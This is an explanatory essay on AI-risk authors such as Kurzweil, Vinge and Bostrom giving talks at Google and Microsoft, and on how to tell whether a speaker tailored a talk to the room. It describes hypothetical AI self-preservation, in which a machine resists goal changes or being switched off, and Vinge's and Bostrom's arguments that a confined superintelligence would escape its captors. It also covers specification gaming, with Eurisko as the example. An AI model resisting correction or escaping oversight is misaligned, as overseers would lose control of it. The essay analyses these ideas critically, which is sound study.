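# Talks by AI risk authors at technology companies, from Authors@Google to the present

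## How company author talks work and what their recordings show

A company author talk is a talk or interview that a visiting author gives to a company's staff, usually as one stop on a book tour. Google's series is the best known. It started in the mid-2000s as Authors@Google and is now called Talks at Google, and its recordings are public on YouTube. Microsoft, Yahoo and Starbucks have also hosted touring authors. Guests at these events have included people who think advanced AI could be dangerous, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They made their case to people whose employers were building it. An author in that position may be tempted to soften the message, or perhaps to sharpen it, and the recordings let outsiders check to some extent whether that happened.

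### How a talk comes about

An author usually needs someone inside the company who wants them to speak there. The journalist John Battelle, who had just published a book about Google, thanked Karen Wickre in Battelle Media's *Reading at Google* (2005) for inviting him to read from it at the company. The writer Scott Berkun gave eight lectures in three days in 2007, including at eBay, Apple, Google and Adobe, and said in *Bay area book tour* that his tours were only possible because people hosted him at their workplaces. At Google, the hosts are volunteers with other jobs. Erika Choung (2011) described a team drawn from across the company in *1000 @Google Talks videos now on YouTube*, and signed as one of its volunteers.

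Outside organisers help arrange company talks. A 2006 Seattle Times story, which survives as KSL's *Authors on the celebrity circuit*, profiled Kim Ricketts, a former bookshop events organiser who arranged readings at Boeing, Starbucks and Microsoft. Her business ran 15 to 20 readings a month in 2004 and about 30 a month in 2006. Ricketts said employees hear about something that interests them, the author meets an interested audience, and the publisher gets a room full of people buying books. Booksellers were less enthusiastic, and Robert Sindelar of Third Place Books said some shops relied entirely on about five big author events a year and would close without them.

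According to Adweek's summary of a San Francisco Chronicle report, Ricketts also estimated that 10 to 20 percent of people at a bookshop event buy the book, compared with 50 to 80 percent at a company. She was selling the service, so her figures should be treated with caution. Berkun sold about 50 books to about 360 people, or one in seven, which is closer to her bookshop rate (though his tour included a bookshop, and he may not have counted copies that companies bought). Google often bought a hundred or more copies itself and gave them to staff. An order that size is welcome to a publisher but unlikely to make a well-known author rewrite an argument. Access to the audience is probably the bigger draw.

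The company gets a perk for its staff and some prestige by association. An hour seems to have been a common slot in the early years. In *Video of Authors@ Google*, the investigative journalist Antonia Juhasz listed her talk as closed to the public and running from 1:00 to 2:00 on a Monday afternoon in December 2008. Staff questions had to fit into the same hour. Some recent episodes are much shorter. Google's *Map Men* (2026), with two comedians who had written a book about bad maps, runs 29 minutes.

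A talk is published only if both the author and Google agree. Mike Franks's *Google Speaker Series on video* (2006) quotes Google's early introduction to a list of authors who "have agreed to release their talks to the world". In a notice still carried on the series' podcast, Google states that speakers license the material to the company and that their opinions are their own.

Google chose guests informally for most of the series' life, until November 2022. Cyprus Mail's *Google sets rules for HQ guest speakers after row over Indian historian* (2022), a Reuters report, describes two cancelled talks that year. The first, in April, was by Thenmozhi Soundararajan, who campaigns against caste prejudice, and the second, in November, was by Rajiv Malhotra, who has attacked such activists. Days after the second cancellation, Google required staff to submit a proposal to a review team at least 12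 weeks ahead and to wait for an answer before contacting the speaker. It also asked them to consider whether there was "a business reason for hosting the speaker". Engage's *Google Approved Speakers*, a booking agency's page for Google employees, adds that the company is unlikely to approve people with a history of commentary on sensitive political topics. The reviewers would decide whether that covers a writer who campaigns for a legal ban on some kinds of AI. Bostrom's and Tegmark's visits, in 2014 and 2017, predate these rules. For later years, the absence of a talk might mean either that nobody proposed one or that the reviewers rejected it.

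### Google's series and Microsoft's lectures

People at Google disagree slightly about when the series began. Choung dated it to the fall of 2005, with Malcolm Gladwell and James Surowiecki as the first guests, after staff noticed some remarkable people passing through the hallways. Elisabeth Leoni (2017), in *Talks at Google*, gave 2006 and said that the earliest speakers were Google employees. Battelle read to nearly 200 staff in October 2005, so authors were certainly coming by then, whatever the programme was called.

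The program grew quickly. Ricky Opaterny (2007) reported in *Authors@Google* that by April 2007 seven US offices were taking part, along with London and Dublin, and the team had just opened a video archive on YouTube. The thousandth video went up in March 2011. That year the team also streamed a talk live to the public for the first time, with the novelist George R. R. Martin, and more than 25 Google offices tuned in. A founding volunteer describes that talk on Google's blog, and also recalls unplugging the café refrigerators so that people could hear Noam Chomsky. Leoni counted more than 4,000 events by June 2017, at about 12 a week.

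The series was still releasing author episodes in April 2026. Google also films authors in other settings. Google's *Walter Isaacson on curiosity and creativity in the AI age* (2026), from November, presents a conversation with the biographer on the company's blog. A video like this may have been filmed without any staff in the room.

Touring authors also spoke on Microsoft's campus. One employee, in a post on Microsoft's website, called the visiting speakers a "hidden" perk and listed a single week's guests, who included a celebrity librarian, a historian and the US Secretary of Homeland Security. But many of the talks that Microsoft recorded came from Microsoft Research, the company's research laboratory, where lectures are part of the work. *Multi-University/Research Lectures* (2003), a blog post from two years before Google's series began, directed readers to Microsoft's public archive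 of recorded talks and gave as an example a talk on the gap between processor speed and memory speed. *Shows*, an index by walkingcat, lists talks from one week in November 2017, including half-hour talks on finding mutations in genomes and on the statistics of the microbiome, and an hour-long talk on teaching computers to describe video.

Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Distinguished Research Lecture Series* (2014) announced that the Cambridge laboratory in England also ran a quarterly series of public lectures by prominent scientists. Speakers there had less control over the recording than Google's guests did. According to a notice in the University of Cambridge's talks listing, *Auditorium, Microsoft Research Ltd*, Microsoft would own the copyright and could distribute the video as it saw fit.

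An author at Microsoft Research speaks where specialists usually present results to other specialists, while an author at Google may speak in the same series as a chef. The contrast isn't perfect, since the Microsoft Research site also has *Where'd You Go Bernadette*, which features the novelist Maria Semple. But if the same person sounds drier and more technical at Microsoft, the seminar setting could explain the difference without reference to the company's interests.

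### The ideas the speakers assume

The AI risk talks lean on a handful of ideas that the speakers often have only a few minutes to explain.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A system that outdid the best people at physics, law, persuasion and running a company would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't, because it can only play chess.

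An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every such task would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. The speed of this process depends on whether each step makes the next one easier. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total is then never more than two years, however many redesigns there are. If instead each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have already been made, progress becomes very slow. Much of the disagreement about the idea is over which series is closer to the truth. Earlier writers tended to speak of the Singularity, a predicted period when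 greater-than-human intelligence would drive technological change too fast or strange to foresee. That term was in use when the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker visited Google in 2008.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend. A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove patients from the list, which would follow the instruction but isn't what anyone wanted. Bostrom and Russell also write about the control problem.

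The orthogonality thesis is the usual reply to people who ask why a very intelligent machine wouldn't see that this was a bad idea. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine could understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still care only about printing postage stamps. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, and it leaves open whether any real method of building AI would produce one.

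Instrumental convergence explains why strange goals could be dangerous. Agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. The stamp-printing machine and a machine meant to cure malaria have unrelated final goals, but both do better with more computing power, and both fail if someone switches them off. So even a harmless-sounding goal could put a capable system at odds with the people in charge of it. The argument is strongest for systems that plan over long periods and pursue their goals without limit, and much weaker for a system that does a small job and stops.

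### How to tell whether a speaker fitted the talk to the room

Tailoring here means changing an argument, examples, tone or requests for a particular audience. A talk can differ from the speaker's book without being tailored, because an hour is too short to cover three hundred pages and people are looser on stage than in print. *Videos of talks*, an essay on Google Research's website, makes the same point about scientists, who are less formal and more speculative when they speak. So an author whose book ends with a warning about extinction may tell Google's staff that AI could do enormous good if they are careful, without meaning to flatter them. The fair comparison is with another talk by the same person about the same book on the same tour, because the material is the same and the speaker has had little time to change their mind.

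Michael Nielsen's *book tour* gives a schedule almost ideal for comparing company talks with public ones. Nielsen was scheduled to appear at Authors@Google and the San Francisco Public Library on 15 November, and at a Microsoft colloquium and Town Hall Seattle on 16 November. If an argument came up at the library but not at Google, the reason could be chance or a short slot. If it was also missing at Microsoft and came up again at Town Hall, the audience would be a much better explanation. Bostrom's 2014 tour also included Microsoft and Google, but few tours leave such a neatly matched set of recordings.

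When a speaker adapts a talk for a company, some changes matter more than others. Swapping examples is ordinary good manners. When Salman Rushdie came to Google in 2008 to present a novel, he warned that the company's book-search service could destroy the publishing industry, according to Electrostani's *Rushdie @ Google* (2008), an attendee's report. He seems to have picked the subject for that audience, even though it reflected badly on Google. Tone can change for equally innocent reasons, since a speaker may tell engineers more jokes about software. It is more serious if the argument changes, for instance if the speaker drops a premise or gives a lower probability of disaster to the people who might cause it. A change in what the speaker asks the audience to do is also more serious. It would be telling if a speaker asked a public audience to support regulation but a company audience only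 to stay curious, or asked more of the company's engineers than of anyone else.

Omissions from these talks are the hardest thing to interpret. Battelle worried about being booed off Google's campus because his book also dealt with privacy concerns and allegations of arrogance. By his own account, he read selections from the early years and a passage about Google's future. He may have chosen them out of tact or because they read well aloud, but there is no way to tell without another reading from the same weeks to compare. Hosts also influence what authors talk about. Microsoft's interviewer asked Semple how she had got the everyday details of Microsoft so right, which called for an answer about Microsoft whatever she had planned to discuss.

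The rival expectation is that touring authors prepare one talk and repeat it with little tailoring. This should be the starting assumption, since someone who gives eight lectures in three days, as Berkun did, isn't writing eight different ones. If it's right, recordings from one tour should share their order, examples and even jokes, and differ mostly in the questions, where nobody can rely on a script. Answers therefore need to be analyzed separately, because even a perfectly consistent speaker will say different things to audiences that ask different questions.

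Even a complete recording is weak evidence about the staff. It rarely shows how many came, and those who did chose to, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Viewers in other offices don't appear, and YouTube view counts don't separate employees from everyone else. Five people may ask questions while a hundred sit silent, and the silent ones may be persuaded, bored, or too polite to dismiss the speaker openly. The archive also has gaps. Google now says that all the talks are recorded and available on YouTube, but in 2007 Opaterny said only that the team had posted many of them.

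Recording also affects what authors say, because those who know the video is going on YouTube are addressing the public as well as the staff. That makes it risky to tell the company something more soothing than what they wrote in the book. If authors do adjust their message for the people building AI, they are more likely to do it in conversation afterwards. When Battelle finished reading, Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, came up to say hello and they chatted about the book. Battelle described the conversation in one sentence on his blog and didn't say what Schmidt thought of the book.

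## Singularity authors at Google before 2014

Other visitors had told Google's staff about machines smarter than people before Bostrom did. Between 2007 and 2012, staff could hear two science fiction writers, an AI researcher who was trying to build such a machine, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave at least two talks and then took a job at Google. When these guests and their hosts wrote about the visits, they mostly discussed whether and how soon such machines would come, and wrote much less about what might go wrong.

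### Goertzel and Rucker

Ben Goertzel spoke on 30 May 2007 to a group of Google's researchers and engineers. The subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can cope with roughly the whole range of problems people can, and Goertzel ran a small company, Novamente, that was trying to build it. Goertzel (2007) wrote up the visit the same week in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*

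Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, introduced the talk with a joke, which Goertzel reconstructed from memory. Google's co-founder Larry Page had supposedly asked whether the company should be doing something about thinking machines, so Norvig opened the project planning software, extended it far enough into the future, and entered "human-level intelligence" for 2030. Within an hour, a colleague had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. Goertzel took the date as half serious and, in a cynical moment, suspected that setting it 23 years away was a way of leaving the problem to somebody else. Norvig seems to have been just as cautious in another talk. In *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blogger who heard him speak at that year's Singularity Summit conference called the talk extremely pragmatic and expected steady evolution from Google.

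Goertzel thought Google was too slow, if anything. He saw AGI as a conceptual problem about how cognition works, which a company that hires for coding skill and relies on huge amounts of data wouldn't solve. That judgment now looks wrong, since the most capable systems depend heavily on both. He wished Google would put its money and hardware behind AGI, and predicted that if the company ever had one, it would have bought it rather than built it. Danger comes up once in the account, in a bracketed aside about whether Google's slogan "Don't Be Evil" could serve as a philosophy of "Friendly AI", a term for AI designed to be safe for people, but Goertzel decided not to go into it. The other talks were similarly optimistic. According to The New Atlantis (2009), which covered a later Singularity Summit, Goertzel had given a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the proviso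 that it would take ten years if people really tried.

Some of the younger staff were interested, and Goertzel enjoyed the follow-up conversations. But Goertzel was tired and ill that day, rushed some of the better points and left out the usual rousing conclusion. Anyone who compared the recording with Goertzel's other talks might wrongly conclude that Google's audience had something to do with the missing ending.

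Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher known for trying to give computers common sense, had also spoken at Google by late 2007. In the abstract, which a blogger copied into *Computers versus Common Sense* (2007), Lenat asked why nobody had yet built HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He answered that computers lack the millions of everyday facts that people rely on, and he promised a realistic timetable for fixing this. Although HAL kills most of its crew, the abstract presents it only as an engineering goal that the field had missed.

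Norvig hosted Rudy Rucker on 20 May 2008 for a Google Tech Talk, although Rucker had come to read from a novel, *Postsingular*. In it, self-replicating machines take the Earth apart to run a simulation of it, but telling that story didn't commit Rucker to a forecast. In a note to the recording, Rucker (2008) described a twenty-minute reading "followed by a difficult Q&A period". He didn't explain what made it difficult. The engineers may have attacked the science, asked for predictions that he didn't want to make, or hardly spoken at all, so his description isn't evidence that Google's staff were hostile to talk of the Singularity.

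### Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil spoke at Google on 1 July 2009 as part of Authors@Google. The recording, *Ray Kurzweil on The Web Within Us*, runs 59 minutes, and its blurb describes a future era when humans escape their genetic legacy and reach "inconceivable heights of intelligence". The blurb doesn't show how Kurzweil divided the hour or what the staff asked. Twelve days later, in the same town, Dag Spicer of the Computer History Museum recorded a long conversation with Kurzweil. The transcript, *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), sets out Kurzweil's reasoning in full. When Spicer asked how Kurzweil would explain this vision of the future to an intelligent 12-year-old, the answer was "Same way I would explain it to anyone else", so the interview is probably a good guide to what Google staff heard.

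Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process uses each new capability to produce the next, so each stage arrives faster than the last. He thinks technology works this way too, and calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns. The first inventions, such as stone tools and fire, took tens of thousands of years, the printing press took two centuries, and the telephone took fifty years to reach a quarter of the population.

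Kurzweil said people miss this because human intuition is linear. Taking 30 steps of one gets you to 30, while doubling 30 times gets you to about a billion. His example was the Human Genome Project, whose critics were pleased that it had finished only 1 percent of its work at the halfway point. But if the amount finished doubles every year, 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent, and Kurzweil told Spicer that the project finished seven years later.

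Kurzweil then applied the same arithmetic to computers. As a student at MIT, he had shared a machine that filled half a building and cost tens of millions of dollars. By 2009 a phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billion-fold gain in computing per dollar, and he said the next 25 years would bring another. That requires a doubling every ten months. Kurzweil put the doubling time at eleven months, which would give a gain of only about 160 million-fold, but he also believed it was shrinking, from three years in 1900 to two in 1950 and one in 2000. If it kept shrinking, that would make up the difference.

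Kurzweil argued that the trend would continue after chips could shrink no further, because it had already continued through several changes of technology. Plotted from the 1890 US census onwards, computing per dollar rose smoothly through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with no visible effect from the Depression or either world war. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat ones reached their limit.

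More computing power doesn't by itself mean more intelligence, so Kurzweil's argument needed two further steps. First, Kurzweil estimated how much computing the brain does, counting a hundred trillion connections between neurons, each making about 200 calculations a second. The total is 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, close to the 10^16 that Kurzweil thought enough to simulate a whole brain and expected $1,000 to buy by 2019. Second, Kurzweil argued that engineers could develop the software by copying the brain's methods piece by piece, since brain scans were also improving exponentially and researchers had already modelled about 20 regions. Kurzweil expected both hardware and software to be ready by 2029, when machines would match the full flexibility of human intelligence.

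Kurzweil's computing trend had a century of data behind it, but many of his other extrapolations had much weaker support. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted 20,000 years of progress in the 21st century, on the basis that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate (10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024)). If each is counted at its opening rate, the total is half that. The bigger problem is that progress, unlike calculations per dollar, has no unit of measurement. Extrapolations from measurable trends can also be wrong. Kurzweil told Spicer that solar power was doubling every two years and was eight doublings away from meeting all the world's energy needs, which implied it would meet them by about 2025. It still supplies only a small part of them.

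But even if the computing forecast is exactly right, it covers only how many calculations a dollar will buy in 2029, not what goals the resulting machines will have. The stamp-printing machine and the one meant to cure malaria could run on identical hardware and sit at the same point on Kurzweil's graph, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, extra computing power needn't change either one's goal. Kurzweil conceded something similar at the end of the interview, when he said that the overall power of these technologies is very predictable but that people can argue about "whether promise or peril will be more important".

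When Spicer raised the subject of danger, Kurzweil said that AI at or above the human level would have the power to destroy us unless we build our moral values into it. He said the only protection against a hostile AI smarter than you would be an even smarter one on your side, so people had better not get into that situation. He credited the term "friendly AI" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that the problem was urgent. This is a serious warning, but the whole answer on danger takes up only about a page and a half of a 16-page transcript, and much of it concerns the fall of the Soviet Union, engineered viruses and antivirus software.

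Kurzweil's main reason for optimism was that humans and machines would merge. Tiny computers would enter the brain through the bloodstream and extend people's intelligence, so there would be no separate civilisation of machines to fight. But he expected human-level machines by 2029 and devices the size of a blood cell only around 2034, with millions of them in people's bodies "a few decades" away. By those dates, machines as capable as people would exist outside anyone's brain for at least five years. If computing per dollar doubles every eleven months, it grows more than fortyfold in that time. The merger couldn't protect anyone during those years, so safety would depend on whether the builders had got the machines' values right, and Kurzweil said little about how they would do that.

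### Vinge's essay and Vinge's visit

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had considered the same prospect sixteen years before Kurzweil's talk and found it much more frightening than Kurzweil did. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay first presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil's 2029 falls inside that window, as does the 2030 of Norvig's joke. Both Vinge and Kurzweil relied on the steady improvement of hardware, but Vinge wrote that "the human era will be ended", a line that John Ottinger (2011) quoted in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*.

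Vinge reached his conclusion by asking what would happen after Good's intelligence explosion. Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought Good had passed over the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

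Vinge thought people would build the machine even if governments banned it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge also thought that locking the machine up wouldn't work, and asked readers to imagine being shut in their own home by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few years of planning the prisoner would surely find a way out. People could instead build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to work would also make it less able than an unrestricted version, and competition would favour the more dangerous unrestricted one. If all of these measures failed, Vinge thought humans could go physically extinct, and wasn't sure that this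 was the scariest possibility.

In the prison story, Vinge assumes without giving a reason that the machine would want to get out, as a human prisoner would. Instrumental convergence would supply a reason, but he doesn't make that argument. The point about competition is harder to dismiss because it depends only on rivals fearing that they will fall behind, not on what machines want.

Vinge also examined intelligence amplification, the idea Kurzweil would later rely on, which means making people smarter by linking them ever more closely with computers. Vinge thought this was probably an easier route to superhuman minds than pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but that wasn't clear. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and carry millions of years of evolved rivalry with them, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder. If Vinge is right, merging people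 with computers wouldn't solve the problem of machines' goals, because the merged minds would have the goals of ambitious people. He still saw some room for hope because people can influence the starting conditions, though it's hard to know which changes would help.

Brad Templeton interviewed Vinge at Google in 2012 for the Authors@Google series. Templeton had ties to Google X, the company's laboratory for long-shot projects, and to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation named after Vinge's idea. In *My interview with Vernor Vinge*, Templeton (2012) said they discussed Vinge's career, his major novels, his latest novel, *The Children of the Sky*, and the Singularity. The recording, *Vernor Vinge & The Singularity*, runs an hour and ten minutes. Neither Templeton's post nor the video description includes the staff's questions or mentions extinction.

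If Vinge was gentler at Google than in his 1993 essay, there are ordinary explanations. The essay argues about one subject throughout, whereas Templeton chose the questions at Google and had to cover Vinge's whole career and a new novel. Vinge may also have changed his mind in the intervening nineteen years. Ottinger's interview would make a better comparison, since it was about the same novel only a year earlier, and Ottinger asked directly whether Vinge still expected the Singularity within 20 to 30 years. There's little reason to think a technical audience made Vinge timid, since he had originally presented the bleak version at a meeting that a government aerospace laboratory helped pay for.

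### From visiting author to colleague

Kurzweil returned to Google in late 2012 with a new book, *How to Create a Mind*. Talks at Google (2022) dates the video to that November, and LearnOutLoud's *How to Create a Mind* names the host as Boris Debic, who later hosted Bostrom. The book's main subject was the software half of the 2009 argument. It argued that engineers could build even more intelligent machines by working out precisely how the brain functions. The talk's description lists moral intelligence, the origins of consciousness and the prospect of merging with the technology among its topics.

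A month later, on Friday 14 December 2012, Kurzweil announced that he would join Google that Monday as a director of engineering, Agence France-Presse reported in *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012). He pointed out that Google now had both self-driving cars and phones that answer questions, which critics had called unrealistic predictions in 1999. Norvig, who had joked about 2030 five years earlier, told the agency that Google appreciated Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking".

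Kurzweil already knew Google's leaders before the November talk, so it was probably not a job interview. He told Spicer in 2009 that he had just written a study of solar energy with Larry Page. The appointment does not show that Google had accepted the 2029 forecast. Kurzweil spoke of practical systems and hard problems in computer science, and Norvig spoke of projects the company was already working on.

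After Kurzweil joined Google, any author who warned its engineers about superintelligence was speaking to colleagues of the best-known optimist on the subject. When Bostrom spoke there in 2014, Kurzweil attended and asked a question.

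## Bostrom presents Superintelligence at Microsoft and Google, 2014

Nick Bostrom spoke at Google in September 2014 while touring with his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argues in the book that machines much smarter than people could take control of the future, and might wipe people out, unless somebody first works out how to give them suitable goals. Most of the book is about this danger, which Kurzweil had covered in a page and a half of his 2009 interview.

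### The tour

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded and directed, published a schedule with seven American stops. He was to start on 3 September at Noblis, a nonprofit technology contractor near Washington, and go on to Harvard and Chicago. On 9 September he was due at Microsoft Research at 1:30 pm and at Town Hall Seattle, a public venue, at 6 pm. The Town Hall event had sold out. He was then due at Google's headquarters at 1 pm on 11 September and at the University of California, Berkeley, at 7 pm on 12 September. The European dates included London on 23 September and ended in Oxford on 13 October. The London date was probably the talk at the Royal Society of Arts that 33rd Square's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) covered.

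The two Seattle talks, scheduled less than five hours apart, should offer the tour's best evidence of whether Bostrom adapted his talks for company and public audiences. However, no recording, transcript or first-hand report of the Microsoft talk has been found. The schedule lists the talk but doesn't record what Bostrom said or what Microsoft's researchers asked.

The Google and Berkeley talks were thirty hours apart, and recordings of both exist. Google published its video on 22 September, according to the description copied in Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014). Boris Debic, who had also hosted Kurzweil in 2012, hosted the Google talk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, organised the Berkeley event. MIRI's *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014) advertised an introduction by Stuart Russell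 and 150 seats. MIRI later announced that the broadcaster C-SPAN had released a video and transcript. The Oxford talk was streamed live on YouTube, and University of Oxford's *Superintelligence* (2015) provides 72 minutes of audio.

*AI*, a case study the University of Oxford wrote for a national assessment of its research, lists a talk by Bostrom at "Google Deepmind" on 22 September 2014 among the institute's dealings with industry. Most likely somebody at Oxford copied the date from YouTube and named the wrong part of Google, since Google posted the Mountain View video that day and the entry appears in a list of websites and media. But Bostrom could have spoken at DeepMind, which is in London, because he was due in the city the next day.

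### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind that year. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, gave the reported price as half a billion dollars. DeepMind aimed to build general AI, and shortly before the sale it had published results from a program that learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. The program beat every earlier algorithm at six of the games and played three at a superhuman level. In the boxing game, it learned to pin its opponent down and keep punching.

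DeepMind attached two conditions to the sale. Google could never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it got closer to AI. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's in Oxford, told Khatchadourian that the institute was happy DeepMind was among those most likely to succeed, because people at DeepMind recognised there were problems.

Google already had a lot of the world's machine learning talent. *he's the sort of genius who's not very good at boiling a kettle* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, copies a press passage in which Norvig estimates that, before the purchase, the company employed less than 50 percent of the leading experts "but certainly more than 5%". So Bostrom's hosts may have been closer than anyone else to building what he was worried about, and their employer had accepted, at least on paper, that it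 might need special oversight. That probably made his subject sound less outlandish in 2014 than it would have in 2007. He also wasn't a stranger to the company, since a list of talks by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) includes a Google event in Brussels in March 2014.

### From gorillas to the control problem

On tour, Bostrom gave a condensed summary of the book, so the book's order is the best available guide to the order of the talk. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review by a researcher then at Arizona State University, follows the argument through the chapters. Amara has a transcript of *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the TED talk Bostrom gave the next March, which gives a sense of how the argument sounded aloud. Google's description of its video describes the book, so it doesn't establish which steps Bostrom had time for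 there.

Bostrom's argument starts by comparing people with gorillas. Human brains have some abilities that other animals' brains lack, and people owe their dominant position to those abilities. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. This happened because people wanted other things and were better at getting them, and it didn't require anyone to hate gorillas. If machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, people could end up in the same position.

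The comparison is memorable but a bit loose. Humanity dominates gorillas by using tools and institutions that a very large number of people built over thousands of years, which one person alone in a forest couldn't do. Bostrom was aware of this. In his essay *Superintelligence* (2009), published five years before the tour, he credited brains with social organisation and accumulated science as well as individual cleverness. A critic could still say that the first very smart machine would be more like one genius facing everyone else than like humanity facing the gorillas. Bostrom's best answer is that software can be copied, so one system could become a large workforce as fast as its owner, or the system itself, could find computers to run it on.

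Bostrom's book describes several ways to reach superintelligence. Scientists might scan a human brain and run it as a faster simulation, improve people genetically, connect brains to computers, or link people and machines in vast networks. Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route, and that machines would eventually have enormous advantages over brains. Engineers can edit software and keep adding memory and processing power. He told the TED audience that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can be as big as a warehouse.

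Bostrom was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil. Brundage quotes the book as giving human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. In Bostrom's poll of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. At TED, he said AI was still nowhere near a person's ability to learn and plan across different domains.

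Bostrom also argued that AI could advance quickly once it gets close to the human level. Following Yudkowsky, he thinks a village idiot and Einstein are almost next to each other on the scale of intelligence, though people tend to picture them far apart. Their brains are nearly identical, and whatever separates them may be easy to reproduce in a machine. AI could therefore seem to advance slowly for decades, as researchers work up to the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, and then go past the whole human range before anyone has raised the alarm.

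In the book's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it, which Bostrom calls optimization power, divided by how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. Early on, people supply the effort. Past a crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If effort is then proportional to intelligence, *I*, the rate of improvement is c*I*/*R*, where c is a constant and *R* is recalcitrance. If *R* stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is steady and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If *R* rises with the square of *I*, there is no explosion because growth slows, with each doubling taking four times as long as the one before.

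So nearly everything depends on *R*, and nobody knew how it would behave. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, thought AI might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which would make *R* climb very steeply. The researcher Katja Grace doubted the top half of the fraction, since she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress much faster. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether intelligence is a single quantity. He saw it as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental tools. He thought a whole economy invents those tools, so he couldn't see how one project would get far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom's worst case depends on some version of that happening, because in it a single AI gets far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. Bostrom conceded that a slow takeoff was possible, but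 claimed that a fast or moderate one was likely enough to prepare for.

Bostrom next relies on the orthogonality thesis, which he bases on a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. By that definition, a machine could, without contradiction, be as clever as Einstein and want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes wisdom will dislike the definition, but changing it wouldn't make the machine any less capable.

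Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's reason for thinking that even a grass counter could be dangerous. One of the useful means it lists is keeping one's present goals, which matters especially to engineers. If the programmers notice their mistake and try to change the machine's goal, fewer blades of grass will get counted, so the machine has a reason, given its current goal, to stop them. Developers ordinarily release software and fix it later, but that approach fails if the product is capable enough to resist the fix.

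Careful instructions don't obviously help either. Stuart Armstrong, another colleague of Bostrom's, pointed out that a machine told to keep people safe and happy might entomb them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Similar things had already happened on a tiny scale. Khatchadourian retells the book's example of Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game. It entered a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and easily beat the human players. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko had done what its programmer wanted, which was to win. The story shows that an optimiser can find strategies nobody thought to forbid, but not that a program would resist being switched off.

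Bostrom doubts that people could keep such a machine locked up, for roughly the reason Vinge gave with his prisoner. He applies the same doubt to an option that sounds much safer, an "oracle" that only answers questions. He told Khatchadourian that there might be processes inside an oracle that behave like agents. Suppose somebody asks whether a DeLorean can be turned into a time machine. To answer well, the system has to test hypotheses, and if it's connected to a police computer, the most informative test might involve impounding a DeLorean. The example is fanciful, but answering a hard question does take planning and resources. The argument is weaker against an oracle that has no outside connections and a fixed limit on computing time. Bostrom replies that a superintelligence might be clever enough to find a way around any barrier people put up, a claim that is very hard to test.

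Bostrom concludes that people should solve the control problem before they build superintelligence. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper and put off working out how to tame it until they've found an egg. Bostrom worries that control will take longer to solve than AI. If so, AI being far away gives people little reason to wait. For example, if superintelligence is 40 years off and control takes 30 years of work, researchers who start now will finish with ten years to spare, but if they wait 15 years, they will finish five years too late. One objection is that early work may be wasted, since nobody knows what the machines will be like. If the first 15 years of work in the example achieved nothing, starting early would gain nothing.

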